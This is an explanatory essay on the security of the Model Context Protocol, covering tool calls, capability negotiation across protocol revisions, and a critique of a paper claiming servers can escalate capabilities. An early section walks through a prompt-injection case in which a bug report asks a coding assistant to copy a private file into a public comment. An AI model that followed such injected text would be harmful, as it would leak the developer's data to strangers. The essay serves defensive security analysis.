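# Security of the interfaces that connect AI applications to external tool servers, and the risks of capability negotiation

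## How an AI application talks to a tool server

A large language model only produces text. When a chat assistant looks up a customer record or a coding assistant edits a file, other software performs the action, and the application around the model passes requests and results between them. Developers used to write separate connecting code for each pair of application and service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, defines one message format for all of them. A program that makes a folder, a database or an online service available in this format is called a tool server, and any AI application that supports the format can use it. Anthropic handed the protocol to a fund under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, and the protocol's maintainers rebuilt much of it in July 2026.

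When they announced that release, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) put monthly downloads of their main SDKs (software libraries that each implement the protocol in one programming language) at close to half a billion, a count that surely includes many automated installations. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) nevertheless acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

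Many of the risks are common to any software that communicates over a network, but some are not. The AI application learns only at run time which tools a server offers and which optional features it supports, so it may end up with more tools or features than the person who approved the server agreed to. The model also reads what servers send back as text, alongside the user's own words.

### Host, client and server

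The *host* is the AI application the user works with. It contains the model and controls what the model receives. The *client* is the part of the host that manages the connection to one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. The *server* is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates to a host, and it can run remotely or on the user's own computer. The official overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of Visual Studio Code, a code editor that creates one client for the remote server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another for a local server that reads files.

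The host has most of the responsibility. In the architecture chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification, the host creates the clients, controls their connections, enforces consent and security policy, and keeps the full conversation history. A server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The chapter's first design principle is that servers should be extremely easy to build. This has surely helped the protocol spread, and it presumably also means that many servers come from people who never set out to write security-critical software.

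The running example is a coding assistant on a developer's laptop, connected to two tool servers. The file server is a local program that reads and writes files in the project folder. The issue-tracker server is a remote service that lets the assistant read bug reports and comment on them.

The assistant connects to the file server over stdio, named after a program's standard input and output. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client launches the server as a subprocess and the two exchange messages over those streams, one per line. This involves no network and no login. However, the server normally runs with the developer's own permissions, so the operating system lets a file server meant for one folder also open the developer's mail and stored passwords, unless the host confines it. The stdio rules cover launching, message format and shutdown, and leave confinement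 to the host.

The issue-tracker server runs on the tracker company's machines and serves many customers at once. The assistant reaches it over Streamable HTTP, in which the client sends each message as a separate web request to a single address. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to check the Origin header, where a browser names the website behind a request, and to refuse the request if the header is invalid. Without that check, a malicious web page could use a visitor's browser to reach a server on the visitor's own machine, an attack called DNS rebinding. The check is a MUST, while authenticating callers is only a SHOULD. By convention, software that ignores a MUST does not conform to the standard, but software that ignores a SHOULD may still conform if its developer had good reason. For logins, MCP recommends OAuth, a common way for a user to let one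 service act on their account at another.

Messages have the same meaning on either connection, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of the transports. Calls to the file server differ from calls to the issue tracker in how they travel and who might interfere with them on the way.

### Tools, resources and prompts

Servers offer hosts tools, resources and prompts. *Tools* are functions that fetch information or perform an action, such as writing a file or posting a comment. *Resources* are data for the model or the user to read, such as a file's contents or a database's structure. *Prompts* are reusable templates for a conversation. For example, the issue tracker might offer a template for sorting new bug reports, which the developer selects from a menu.

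For security purposes, prompts, resources and tools differ in who triggers them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Overview* (2026) of server features assigns prompts to the user, resources to the application and tools to the model. A prompt template runs because a person chose it, while a tool runs because the model's output named it. That output depends on everything the model has read so far, including text that no one on the user's side wrote or checked. This is why most of MCP's security problems concern tools.

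A host may let a person review the model's tool calls before they run. The Model Context Protocol specification page *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that the host clearly show which tools the model has. It leaves the design of the interaction to the host.

### One tool call from request to result

Suppose the developer types a request to fix the crash described in issue 412. The host has already sent each server a `tools/list` message and received a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, an optional display title, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The host merges the two lists into one registry, which might hold `read_file`, `write_file`, `get_issue` and `post_comment`, and makes it available to the model.

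The model receives the developer's request and the registry, then produces structured output containing the tool name `get_issue` and the argument 412. The model cannot contact the issue tracker directly, so the host intercepts the output, works out which server the tool belongs to, and may pause to ask the developer for approval. The client for the issue tracker then sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments. Since July 2026, every such message has also included the protocol version and the optional features the client supports, which are used in capability negotiation.

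The server checks the developer's token, looks up the issue and returns a result. In MCP, a result is a list of content items, which may be text, images, audio or links to resources. Here the list has one text item, which contains the bug report and its comments. The host adds this text to the conversation and runs the model again. The next output may well be a call to `read_file`, which the host sends through the other client to the file server.

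At this point, the model's context, the text it works from, contains the host's standing instructions, the descriptions of four tools, the developer's request and a bug report by someone the developer may never have met. Hosts mark where each part came from, and AI companies train their models to respect the marks. But the marks are also input that the model has to interpret, so they do not keep the parts separate the way an operating system keeps two users' files separate.

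### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

*Prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In the example, anyone who can file an issue can try it. They might submit a bug report that describes a crash but also includes a request for the assistant to copy a private file into a public comment. The assistant has tools for reading files and posting comments, so if the model treats the request as the developer's, the host will pass both calls on.

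*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a reference work with a chapter on MCP, ranks the parties by how far they should be trusted. The host comes first, then the client, then the server, which deserves only conditional trust, and last the outside services that supply the server's data. On this view, servers must validate and sanitise all outside data, and the MCP specification also requires them to sanitise what their tools return. This advice is sound for a database query, where a programmer can list the characters that cause trouble. It is much less clear what sanitising a bug report would mean, since a sentence telling the reader to delete the old configuration file may be either an attack or the correct fix.

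A *confused deputy* is a program that is induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. In the classic example, which predates language models, a compiler has permission to write to a system's billing file. A user without that permission names the file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the billing records. Similarly, a stranger with no access to a developer's laptop can write a bug report that gets a coding assistant to read a private file there. Prompt injection is one way to create a confused deputy, but either can occur without the other. The compiler example involves no language model, and injected text that only spoils a summary does not misuse anyone's authority.

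An *attack surface* is the set of points at which an attacker can put something into a system or get something out of it. For the assistant, it includes the points that any networked program has, such as the tracker's web address, the login tokens and the code of both servers, which can contain ordinary programming flaws. It also includes all the text that reaches the model, including tool names and descriptions, bug reports, source files and error messages. A new server therefore usually enlarges the surface as soon as the host connects, before anyone calls its tools, because its descriptions enter the registry. *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, sorts almost forty threats into twelve categories and distinguishes traditional threats that AI and MCP amplify from new attacks.

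### Six security properties, and who upholds them

It is more useful to ask which properties a safe connection would have, and who is responsible for each, than to list threats, because such lists go out of date quickly.

*Authentication* means that each side can verify who is at the other end. The tracker must be able to identify the developer who is calling, and the host must be able to confirm that it has reached the tracker and not an impostor. *Message integrity* means that a message arrives as the sender wrote it, and that every component that handles it acts on the same content. This second requirement has mattered more since July 2026, because clients now copy the tool's name into a header that company gateways can read without opening the message. If the header named `get_issue` and the body named `post_comment`, a gateway might admit a call that it should have stopped. Servers must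 therefore reject a message whose header and body disagree. A message that meets both integrity requirements can still carry harmful content, such as a malicious bug report.

*Least privilege* means that each component has only the permissions its task requires. *Isolation between servers* means that no server can read or alter what passes between the host and another server unless the host allows it.

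The *provenance* of a text is who wrote it. For the bug report, only the tracker records which account wrote each comment, and only the host can keep that information attached to the text as it assembles the model's context. The protocol has little support for this, because the standard annotations on a tool result cover its intended audience, its priority and when it was last changed, but not its author. A server can write the author's name into the result, but the name is then part of the text whose origin is in question.

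*Matching consent* means that what the user approved is what runs. When the developer allows `read_file`, they rely on a name, a display title and a description that all come from the server. The host can show these faithfully along with the arguments, but it cannot inspect the code behind them when the service is remote.

The table shows the division of labour. It uses MUST and SHOULD where the specification pages on tools and on Streamable HTTP do. The other entries follow from the definitions.

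| Property | Who must uphold it | The host's part | The server's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Both | Reach the right address or launch the right program; present a valid token | Authenticate every HTTP connection (SHOULD) |
| Message integrity | Both | Send HTTP headers that match the message body (MUST) | Reject a mismatch (MUST) |
| Least privilege | Both | Connect only the servers the work needs; confine local programs | Implement access controls (MUST); hold narrow credentials |
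| Isolation between servers | Host | Keep the conversation and each server's data away from other servers | None that the host could rely on |
| Provenance | Both | Keep the origin of each text attached to it in the model's context | Report who wrote the text it returns |
| Matching consent | Both | Show the user the tool's inputs and ask before sensitive operations (SHOULD) | Do what the description states and nothing further |

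Five of the six rows describe properties that fail if either the host or the server fails to do its part. If hosts did their part in 99 cases out of 100 and servers in 80, such a property would hold in at most 80. Adding servers makes failure more likely. For provenance, suppose purely for illustration that each server independently has a 95 per cent chance of reporting authorship properly. A host with ten servers then has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95 to the tenth power) that its model's context contains no text of unknown origin, however carefully the host works. Real servers often share libraries and so tend to fail together, which changes the figure, but a company that deploys a careful host still depends on every server it connects. The operator of a careful server likewise depends on every host that calls it.

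The two sides also cannot easily check each other. A `tools/call` message has the same form whether the developer studied the request for a minute or never saw it. MCP cannot enforce its principles in practice because the protocol governs messages, not the dialog boxes on someone's screen.

Under the principles in the 2025 specification, users must consent to and understand all data access and operations, hosts must obtain consent before exposing user data to a server, and everyone should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A draft of the stateless revision of the Model Context Protocol repeats these principles and the sentence about enforcement. However, the "must" in "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" is in lower case, and in both texts the word is binding only in capitals. The tools page does use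 capitals, but there keeping a human in the loop is only a SHOULD. A host that ran every call without asking anyone would go against the principle and the recommendation but break no capitalised requirement about consent on either page. The tools page is stricter with servers, which MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs.

SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the July 2026 rebuild as a shift of critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. That is fair for some duties. For example, the protocol no longer keeps sessions, so a server that has to remember something between calls now issues its own identifiers, and its developer must ensure that each caller is entitled to the identifier it presents. But developers and operators were already responsible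 for consent and honest descriptions.

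## What capability negotiation settles and what it leaves open

MCP has a small core that every program must implement and a larger set of optional features. The file server on the developer's laptop might offer only tools, while the issue tracker also offers prompt templates. A chat application can show its user a form, but a script that runs overnight has no user present. Each side therefore needs to know which optional features the other supports before relying on them.

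A *capability* is an optional protocol feature that one side declares it supports. In *capability negotiation*, the host and server declare their capabilities to each other. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2025), these declarations determine which features are available during a session, which lasts from when a connection opens until it ends.

In capability negotiation, the client sends a list of the features it supports, and the server sends its own. Each may then use the features on the other's list. Despite the name, they don't bargain. Their lists don't need to overlap either, because most core features belong to one side only, such as tools, which the server offers, and forms, which the host shows to the user. Extensions are the exception, since an extension works only if it appears on both lists.

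### The handshake

MCP names its versions by date. In those up to 2025-11-25, the two sides exchange capabilities once, when a connection opens, and Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* requires this to come before anything else. The client starts with an `initialize` request, which contains the protocol version it wants to use, its capabilities, and the name and version of its own software. The server responds with the same items about itself and, optionally, some instructions. The client then sends an `initialized` notification to confirm that it is ready. For the coding assistant and the issue tracker, the request and the response might look like this, leaving out the fields that number each message:

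```json
{ "method": "initialize",
  "params": {
    "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25",
    "capabilities": { "elicitation": { "form": {} }, "sampling": {} },
    "clientInfo": { "name": "coding-assistant", "version": "3.1" } } }

{ "result": {
    "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25",
    "capabilities": { "prompts": {}, "tools": { "listChanged": true } },
    "serverInfo": { "name": "issue-tracker", "version": "8.0" },
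    "instructions": "Search for duplicates before filing an issue." } }
```

`"prompts": {}` means that the server supports prompts and has no further options to declare, though it is easy to misread as an empty list of prompts. A server that doesn't support prompts leaves out the `prompts` key.

Until the server has responded, the client SHOULD NOT send any request except a ping, which only checks that the other side is alive. The server SHOULD send only pings and log messages until the `initialized` notification arrives. After that, both sides MUST use only the capabilities they have negotiated, but the rule itself doesn't prevent a noncompliant program from using others.

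The client's capabilities are services it offers the server. *Roots* are the folders the user is working in, which the client can list for the server. *Sampling* lets the server request that the host run the model on text the server supplies. *Elicitation* lets the server request that the host ask the user for information. The table shows which side declares each main capability.

| Capability | Who declares it | What that side supports | Sub-capabilities |
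|---|---|---|---|
| `roots` | Client | Listing the user's working folders for the server | `listChanged` |
| `sampling` | Client | Running the model on the server's text | `tools`, `context` |
| `elicitation` | Client | Putting the server's questions to the user | `form`, `url` |
| `tools` | Server | Listing tools and running them on request | `listChanged` |
| `resources` | Server | Supplying data to read | `subscribe`, `listChanged` |
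| `prompts` | Server | Supplying prompt templates | `listChanged` |
| `logging` | Server | Sending log messages to the client | None |

A server can also declare `completions`, which suggests values for the arguments of a prompt or resource. Clients and servers can both declare support for long-running tasks and for experimental features. The Model Context Protocol's schema reference describes the known capabilities as "not a closed set", and any client or server can define more. A company that filters capabilities by name therefore needs a rule for names it has never seen.

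### Sub-capabilities and change notices

A sub-capability is an option within a capability. For elicitation, `form` means the host can show a form, and `url` means it can send the user to a web page, for example to enter a password that the host should not see. For compatibility with older software, Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* treats an empty elicitation object as support for forms only. Under `resources`, `subscribe` means a client can ask to be notified when a particular item, such as a file, changes.

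The `listChanged` flag matters most for security. A server that declares it under `tools` indicates that it will notify clients when its list of tools changes. The flag doesn't limit changes to the list. A server may declare it and keep the same tools for years. A server may also add or remove tools without declaring the flag, in which case the host finds out only when it next requests the list.

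Even a server that declares `listChanged` may not notify every host. In the July 2026 revision, sending the notice is recommended (SHOULD) but not required, and it goes only to clients that have opened a notification stream and asked for that type of notice. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*, the server's first message on the stream lists which of the requested types it will honour, so a host can check that tool changes are among them. The notice doesn't identify which tool changed, so to find out, the host has to request the whole list again and compare it with a saved copy.

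### Capabilities on every request

Version 2026-07-28, the stateless revision, has no handshake. Instead, the client includes its protocol version and capabilities in a metadata field called `_meta` in every request. Under the Model Context Protocol overview of that revision, a server MUST reject a request that lacks either. The server also MUST NOT rely on what the client declared in an earlier request, even on the same connection. If a request requires a capability that the client did not declare, the server must return an error that lists what was missing.

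The metadata on one of the assistant's tool calls might look like this:

```json
"_meta": {
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
    "elicitation": { "form": {} },
    "extensions": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/ui": {
        "mimeTypes": ["text/html;profile=mcp-app"] } } } }
```

The sample request in the July release announcement from the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) includes only the client's name and version in its metadata. The sample is presumably abridged, but a server that follows the specification would have to reject the request, so developers should not copy it.

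Per-request declarations give the host finer control. Under the handshake, an assistant that declared elicitation to the issue tracker did so for the whole session. Now it can declare elicitation on calls it makes while the developer is at the keyboard and omit it from overnight calls. A host would lose much of this control if it handled the missing-capability error by automatically retrying with whatever the server had listed, because the server would then determine what the host declares.

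Company gateways benefit less from the change because the headers they read include the protocol version but not the client's capabilities, which are in the message body. A gateway meant to stop hosts from offering sampling therefore has to read the body of every message.

### What `server/discover` returns

Servers no longer send their capabilities when a connection opens, so the client has to request them. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) defines the `server/discover` request for this. The response contains the protocol versions the server supports, its capabilities, its software name and version, and optional instructions for the model. Every server MUST implement the request, but clients may call a tool without sending it first. Clients may also cache the response for as long as the server suggests, which is an hour in the specification's example.

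The client must now declare its capabilities on every request, but it doesn't have to read the server's. Skipping that step saves a round trip, and the host will get an error anyway if it requests something the server lacks. However, a host may use a server for months without any record of what that server declared. A company that wants such a record has to configure its hosts to request the server's capabilities.

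*Tool discovery* means fetching a server's list of tools, and it uses `tools/list` rather than `server/discover`. For the issue tracker, `server/discover` returns the word `tools`, while `tools/list` returns `get_issue` and `post_comment`. The discovery page recommends `server/discover` as a convenient way to present a server's capabilities without calling the separate lists. That is fine for a settings page, but an approval dialog built this way would show the deployer that the tracker supports tools and prompts without showing that it can post comments in the developer's name.

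The server's instructions are free text about how to use its tools. The schema reference permits clients to add them to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. The exchange can therefore deliver text for the model to follow, as well as a list of technical features, before anyone has called a tool.

### Extensions

An *extension* is an optional addition to MCP with its own specification. For example, MCP Apps lets a server return an interactive chart or form for the host to display, and Tasks lets it return a reference to a long-running job that the client can check later. The client and server each list the extensions they support in a map under `extensions`. Each key identifies an extension by vendor prefix and name, and its value contains that extension's settings. In the example above, the assistant declares that it can display MCP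 Apps interfaces written in HTML.

If only one side supports an extension, Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* requires that side either to fall back to core behaviour or to reject the request with an error. Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP Extensions* (2026), the maintainers' guide for developers, emphasises the fallback, in which a program skips an extension it doesn't recognise and everything else keeps working. But a server can also refuse clients that lack an extension it requires, such as one for login.

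According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, extensions are always off by default and need explicit opt-in from the developer. This is a sensible default, but the developer who opts in is the person writing the host or the server, and the company that later installs the host may never see the choice. A server extension can add tools, resources and new kinds of request, and can wrap tool calls in its own code, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation for the official Python SDK.

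An extension's identifier doesn't fully specify its behaviour, because a breaking change normally keeps the same identifier. While an extension is experimental or in beta, its maintainers are supposed to mark such a change with a revision string in the settings, and a program that receives an unknown revision should leave the extension off. Once the extension is stable, its behaviour depends on the protocol version that the two sides use. The vendor prefix is meant to keep two extensions from having the same name, and is not evidence that the owner of the domain in the prefix wrote the code.

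Clients may also lose the ability to refuse an extension by not listing it. If the maintainers move an extension into the core of a future version, its feature becomes core behaviour for every request that declares that version or a later one, whether or not the client lists the extension. A company that had kept the extension off might then get the feature through a routine upgrade, unless that version makes it optional in some other way. Its administrators would have to read the release notes to notice.

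### How a capability differs from a version, a permission and a right

The protocol version sets which edition of the rules applies, and capabilities set which optional parts of it the two sides can use. Version negotiation is closer to bargaining than capability negotiation is. In the handshake, the client proposes a version, the server accepts it or proposes another, and the client should disconnect if it cannot use the server's choice. In the stateless revision, the server rejects a request that uses an unsupported version and lists the versions it supports.

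The protocol version can also change what a capability allows, even when the declaration is the same, as `"sampling": {}` is in both revisions. Under the handshake, it let the server send the host a sampling request as a separate message during the session. Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* has allowed such a request only inside the server's reply to a client that is calling a tool, reading a resource or fetching a prompt. The client then repeats its original request with the answer attached. Servers therefore have fewer opportunities to request sampling from a host that declares it under the new version.

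A capability describes what software can do and does not imply that the user has given permission. When the assistant declares elicitation, it indicates that it can ask the developer a question. The developer may accept, decline, or close the window, and the server must handle refusal. Similarly, declaring `tools` does not entitle a server to have any tool run, because the host makes that decision.

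Permissions can also be set through OAuth *scopes*, which are named permissions attached to a login token, such as permission to read issues but not delete them. The server must check them on each request. MCP keeps authorization separate from capabilities and defines it only for HTTP connections. Programs that communicate over stdio, like the file server, SHOULD NOT use MCP's authorization framework and should take any credentials from their environment. The developer's file server may therefore declare several capabilities without scopes to restrict them, leaving the operating system as the main limit on what it can do.

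The word "capability" can also mislead readers who know operating-system security, where it means nearly the opposite. There, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. An open file on a Unix system works roughly this way. A program can write to the file because it holds the reference, and it can't make up a reference to a file it was never given. This design is a classic remedy for the confused deputy. If the compiler's user had been required to supply a right to the output file along with its name, the compiler would not have overwritten the billing file, because the user had no such right to that file.

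An MCP capability gives no protection of this kind, because it is a word in a message that any program can write. The Model Context Protocol specification page on tools does use the older meaning in its advice on handles, the identifiers that servers now issue in place of sessions. If callers log in, "a handle is a name, not a capability", so holding one proves nothing about the caller's rights. If they don't log in, the server can check only whether they have the handle. The handle then works much like an operating-system capability, so it has to be hard to guess. The page suggests a standard random identifier with 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values.

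People could easily mistake a capability such as `roots` for a permission. Suppose the assistant declares `roots` and gives the file server one folder, the developer's project. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* describes the list of folders as guidance, not access control, and the protocol does not enforce it. Servers SHOULD stay within the folders, but one that opens the developer's mail gets no error from MCP. The same page suggests a picker for users to select the folders a server "should have access to", which a user could reasonably take as a limit. The maintainers deprecated roots in July 2026, along with sampling and logging, but all three will remain in the specification for at least twelve months.

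### A server that declares tools

When the issue tracker declares `tools`, it commits to answering `tools/list`. The declaration doesn't include the number of tools or their names or descriptions. The list may be empty, and it may change over time.

A capability declaration conveys little about a server. A server whose only tool looks up the weather can easily send the same declaration as one whose only tool deletes databases. Excluding tasks, experimental features and extensions, the schema allows only 180 different declarations. Tools and prompts have three options each: absent, present, or present with `listChanged`. Resources have five, because they can be absent or present with any combination of two flags. Logging and completions are each either present or absent, so the total is 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 180.

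The declaration also doesn't need to change when the tools do. Suppose the tracker offers `get_issue` and `post_comment` on Monday and has added `delete_project` by Friday. Its declared capabilities can be identical on both days, so a monitoring system would have to compare the tool lists to detect the change.

The list can also vary by caller, because the specification permits a server to return only the tools that the caller's scopes allow. This is good practice, since a model can't be tricked into calling a tool that the server will not run for that user, but it complicates review. If a security engineer inspects the tracker with a read-only account, `delete_project` may be missing from the list even though a developer with wider scopes would see it. The reviewer needs an account with the same scopes as the people who will use the server.

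Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* records that, as of the July 2026 revision, tool lists no longer vary from one connection to another. A server MUST NOT change its list merely because a caller opened a different connection or made some other request first. This makes a review more informative, but a malicious server could ignore the rule, and a compliant one can still vary its list by date and by login.

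### A host that declares sampling

With sampling, the host provides a service that the server uses. If the assistant includes `"sampling": {}` in a call to the issue tracker, the tracker may reply with text for the assistant's model to process, and then receive the output. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* presents this as a convenience for servers, which need no account with an AI company. Whoever pays for the host's model therefore also pays for the server's use of it.

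This can be reasonable. For example, the tracker might use the model to summarise a thread of two hundred comments before returning it. The host still chooses the model and may edit or refuse requests. Under the specification, a person SHOULD be able to review each request, but this is not mandatory, and a malicious server could misuse the feature.

The sub-capabilities of `sampling` expand what the server can request. If the host declares `sampling.tools`, the server can include definitions of its own tools in a sampling request, and these need not appear in the list that `tools/list` returned. The server runs these tools itself, so they don't give it direct access to the laptop, but someone who had reviewed only the tracker's tool list would not have reviewed the unlisted tools. `sampling.context`, now deprecated, means that the host supports requests to include context from the server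 or from all connected servers. The host may ignore such a request, but a company that wants its servers kept apart has good reason not to declare the option.

### What a deployer has approved

A deployer usually approves a server by adding its launch command or web address to the host's configuration. For the issue tracker, this approves a connection to that address with whatever login the developer uses. For the file server, it approves running a program with the developer's permissions. That is a much larger step, although the two entries may look similar in a configuration file.

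The deployer has probably also approved what the host offers the tracker, because the simplest host to write declares the same capabilities to every server. If the assistant does this and supports sampling, approving the tracker as a source of bug reports also offered it the use of the model. The protocol doesn't require this, since each client makes its own declarations and can change them with each request. A host could let the deployer choose capabilities for each server, with everything off at first.

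A deployer who approves a server has approved particular tools only if the host showed the list and recorded the answer. Approving the server also does not cover tools that it adds later, tools that appear only for accounts with wider scopes, or the instructions that the host may place in the system prompt. Capability negotiation has no rules about approval, so the host can treat the original approval as sufficient in each case without breaking any of its rules.

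A more informative approval would start from `tools/list`, requested with an ordinary user's login. The host would store the names, descriptions and argument schemas, and hold back anything new until someone had looked at it. This would delay new tools, even though run-time discovery exists so that the tracker's company can release a tool without waiting for every host to update. Reviewers who face a constant stream of harmless changes will also probably start approving them unread. A company might reasonably accept changes automatically for a tool that only searches public bug reports, but the delay seems well justified for tools that write, delete or send data elsewhere.

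## Whether a declared capability binds either side

A deployer who relies on declared capabilities, for example by leaving sampling out of what the host offers, needs both sides to keep to their declarations. Protocol revisions that use a handshake require both sides to use only the capabilities they negotiated. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, argue that nothing enforces this rule on servers. They attribute this flaw to the protocol itself, so fixing individual programs would not remove it.

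### The argument that a server can escalate

Their argument runs as follows:

1. A server writes its own declaration, and nobody verifies it.
2. The client has no authoritative source to check the declaration against.
3. The specification does not require anyone to enforce capabilities message by message.
4. A server can therefore declare little when it connects and use more later.

Maloyan and Namiot give the example of a server that declares only `resources` and later sends `sampling/createMessage`, a request for the host to run its model on the server's text. They call this unrestricted escalation and count it as a breach of least privilege, because the server has more privilege than its function requires.

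Servers write their own declarations, and no authority verifies them. Under the stateless revision of the Model Context Protocol, the software names and versions that the two sides send each other are also self-reported, and programs SHOULD NOT rely on them for security decisions.

However, a server gains very little from a false declaration. If it declares `tools` but has none, the host requests the list and gets an empty one or an error. An attacker benefits more from declaring too little, for instance by leaving out `listChanged` and then changing the tools anyway. But an outside authority would find nothing wrong with that declaration, because `listChanged` only means that the server sends notices when its tool list changes, and this server never sends them.

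### The client declares sampling

Maloyan and Namiot's sample server declaration lists `sampling` beside `tools` and `resources`, but in MCP the client declares `sampling` because the host runs the model. They cite version 1.0 of the specification, from December 2024, which is not one of MCP's dated versions. The nearest is 2024-11-05, and that revision's lifecycle page already lists `sampling` as a client capability.

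Sampling is a capability the host declares, so a server that declares only `resources` may still request it if the host has done so. If the host has not declared sampling, the request breaks the rule, whatever the server declared.

This moves much of the responsibility to the host. Offering sampling to every server still violates least privilege, but the host can correct that without a protocol change.

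### From SHOULD to MUST

Whether the specification requires enforcement depends on the revision and on what "enforcement" means. Developers must follow a requirement marked MUST, can set aside one marked SHOULD if they have a valid reason, and can choose whether to include anything marked MAY.

Under revision 2024-11-05, both sides SHOULD use only the capabilities they negotiated. Revision 2025-06-18 changed SHOULD to MUST in that part of the lifecycle rules, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and revision 2025-11-25 kept the MUST. Revision 2025-11-25 was current when Maloyan and Namiot published in January 2026, so their description matches the older wording, which the maintainers had tightened seven months earlier. Under a more specific rule on the sampling page for revision 2025-11-25 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a server MUST NOT send a sampling request that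 includes tools to a client that has not declared `sampling.tools`.

| | 2024-11-05 | 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares sampling | Client, once | Client, once | Client, on every request that offers it |
| Using an undeclared capability | Both sides SHOULD avoid it | Both sides MUST avoid it | Server MUST NOT rely on an undeclared client capability |
| How a server requests sampling | In a separate message | In a separate message | Inside its reply to a client's request |
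| Dedicated error for a missing client capability | None | None | −32021 |

Part of the claim still holds under the stricter wording. The lifecycle rule applies to the side that uses a capability and does not require the receiving side to refuse messages that use an unnegotiated one. If "enforcement at the message level" means a duty to check each incoming message and reject such uses, Maloyan and Namiot are right that the rule contains no such duty. The change to MUST affected which servers count as compliant, but a hostile server's operator has no reason to care about compliance.

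### Refusal by the receiving side

The rule works against an uncooperative sender only if the receiver refuses. With sampling, the receiver is the host, which can always refuse because it runs the model.

According to Model Context Protocol's *client/client*, the reference page for the client in the official TypeScript SDK, the SDK accepts a handler for sampling requests only if the client has declared sampling. A handler is code that a host's developer registers to answer one kind of request, so a host that never declared sampling normally has no code that would run the model for a server. Developers can also install a fallback handler for requests that have no handler of their own, and a host that answered sampling requests there would presumably bypass the check.

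The SDK has a separate check on outgoing requests, which stops a program from sending any that the other side has not declared it can handle. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK (V2)*, this check is off by default because older versions of the SDK did not declare capabilities correctly, and the maintainers intend to turn it on in future. It would catch mistakes in non-malicious programs, but it matters much less as a defence than the check on handlers, because an attacker who runs a server can switch off any check in the server's own software.

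Maloyan and Namiot define a protocol vulnerability as a weakness that affects all compliant implementations. The escalation does not meet that definition, because a compliant host can avoid it by refusing undeclared requests. They answer a similar objection, about how hosts display sampling messages, by arguing that when the specification is silent, safe behaviour is left to each developer. That is a fair reason for the standard to require hosts to refuse undeclared requests. How much this would help depends on how many hosts now answer such requests, and Maloyan and Namiot report no test of a host that had not declared sampling.

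Maloyan and Namiot's point about the missing authority is stronger for tools. A host can refuse to run its own model, but it cannot tell from the declaration whether `get_issue` does what its description states, and no outside party vouches for the declaration or the description. Their proposed certificates are meant to provide that assurance.

### The error for a missing capability

In the stateless revision, a server returns error −32021, `MissingRequiredClientCapability`, when a request needs a capability the client has not declared. For example, the issue tracker might add a tool that has to ask the developer which project a bug belongs to. If an overnight script called this tool without declaring elicitation, the tracker would return this error. Over HTTP, the response also has status 400 (bad request). A request with no capabilities field gets −32602, the code for a malformed request,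 so a client with no optional features still has to send the field with an empty object.

When the server is honest, the script's developer learns from the error what the tool needed, and the server doesn't wait for an answer that will never come. A company could also log the error code. If a tool that worked in September starts returning −32021 in October, it now needs something from the host it didn't need before, and the company should probably investigate.

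A dishonest server can skip the error and put an elicitation or sampling request in its reply anyway, so the host still has to refuse. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers have made refusal easier by no longer allowing servers to send these requests on their own. *2260 Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests*, a proposal they adopted, states that such requests MUST belong to a request from the client, and acknowledges that the protocol's data layer did not enforce this. The protocol's stateless revision no longer supports free-standing requests from servers, and on connections that use it, the TypeScript client drops them without answering. The client passes requests that arrive inside a reply to the registered handlers, up to a set number of rounds.

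### How much of the specification the SDKs implement

Most developers use an SDK and don't write these checks themselves, so a rule that the SDK leaves out may be missing from every program built on it. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) compared all ten official SDKs with the specification clause by clause. They used revision 2025-06-18, whose lifecycle page already had the MUST on negotiated capabilities (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

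Yang and colleagues counted 275 clauses in the specification: 59 unconditional MUSTs (21.5 per cent), 78 MUSTs that apply only in certain circumstances (28.4 per cent), and 138 SHOULDs, MAYs and the like (50.2 per cent). They group the conditional MUSTs with the optional clauses, reasoning that a developer can avoid them by avoiding the circumstances, and conclude that 78.5 per cent of the specification is not mandatory. That figure reasonably describes what an SDK can omit, but it understates what binds a particular product. The issue tracker has to communicate over HTTP, so every MUST for HTTP servers binds its developers as much as an unconditional one.

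Their tool first parses each SDK's source code into a common format that lists function definitions, function calls and the conditions under which each call runs. A language model then takes one clause at a time, searches the list for relevant functions, reads the matching code and judges whether the SDK implements the clause. If its confidence is too low, it searches again with new keywords, and after a set number of attempts it searches the whole code base. The 2,750 checks cost $541.87, or about 20 cents each.

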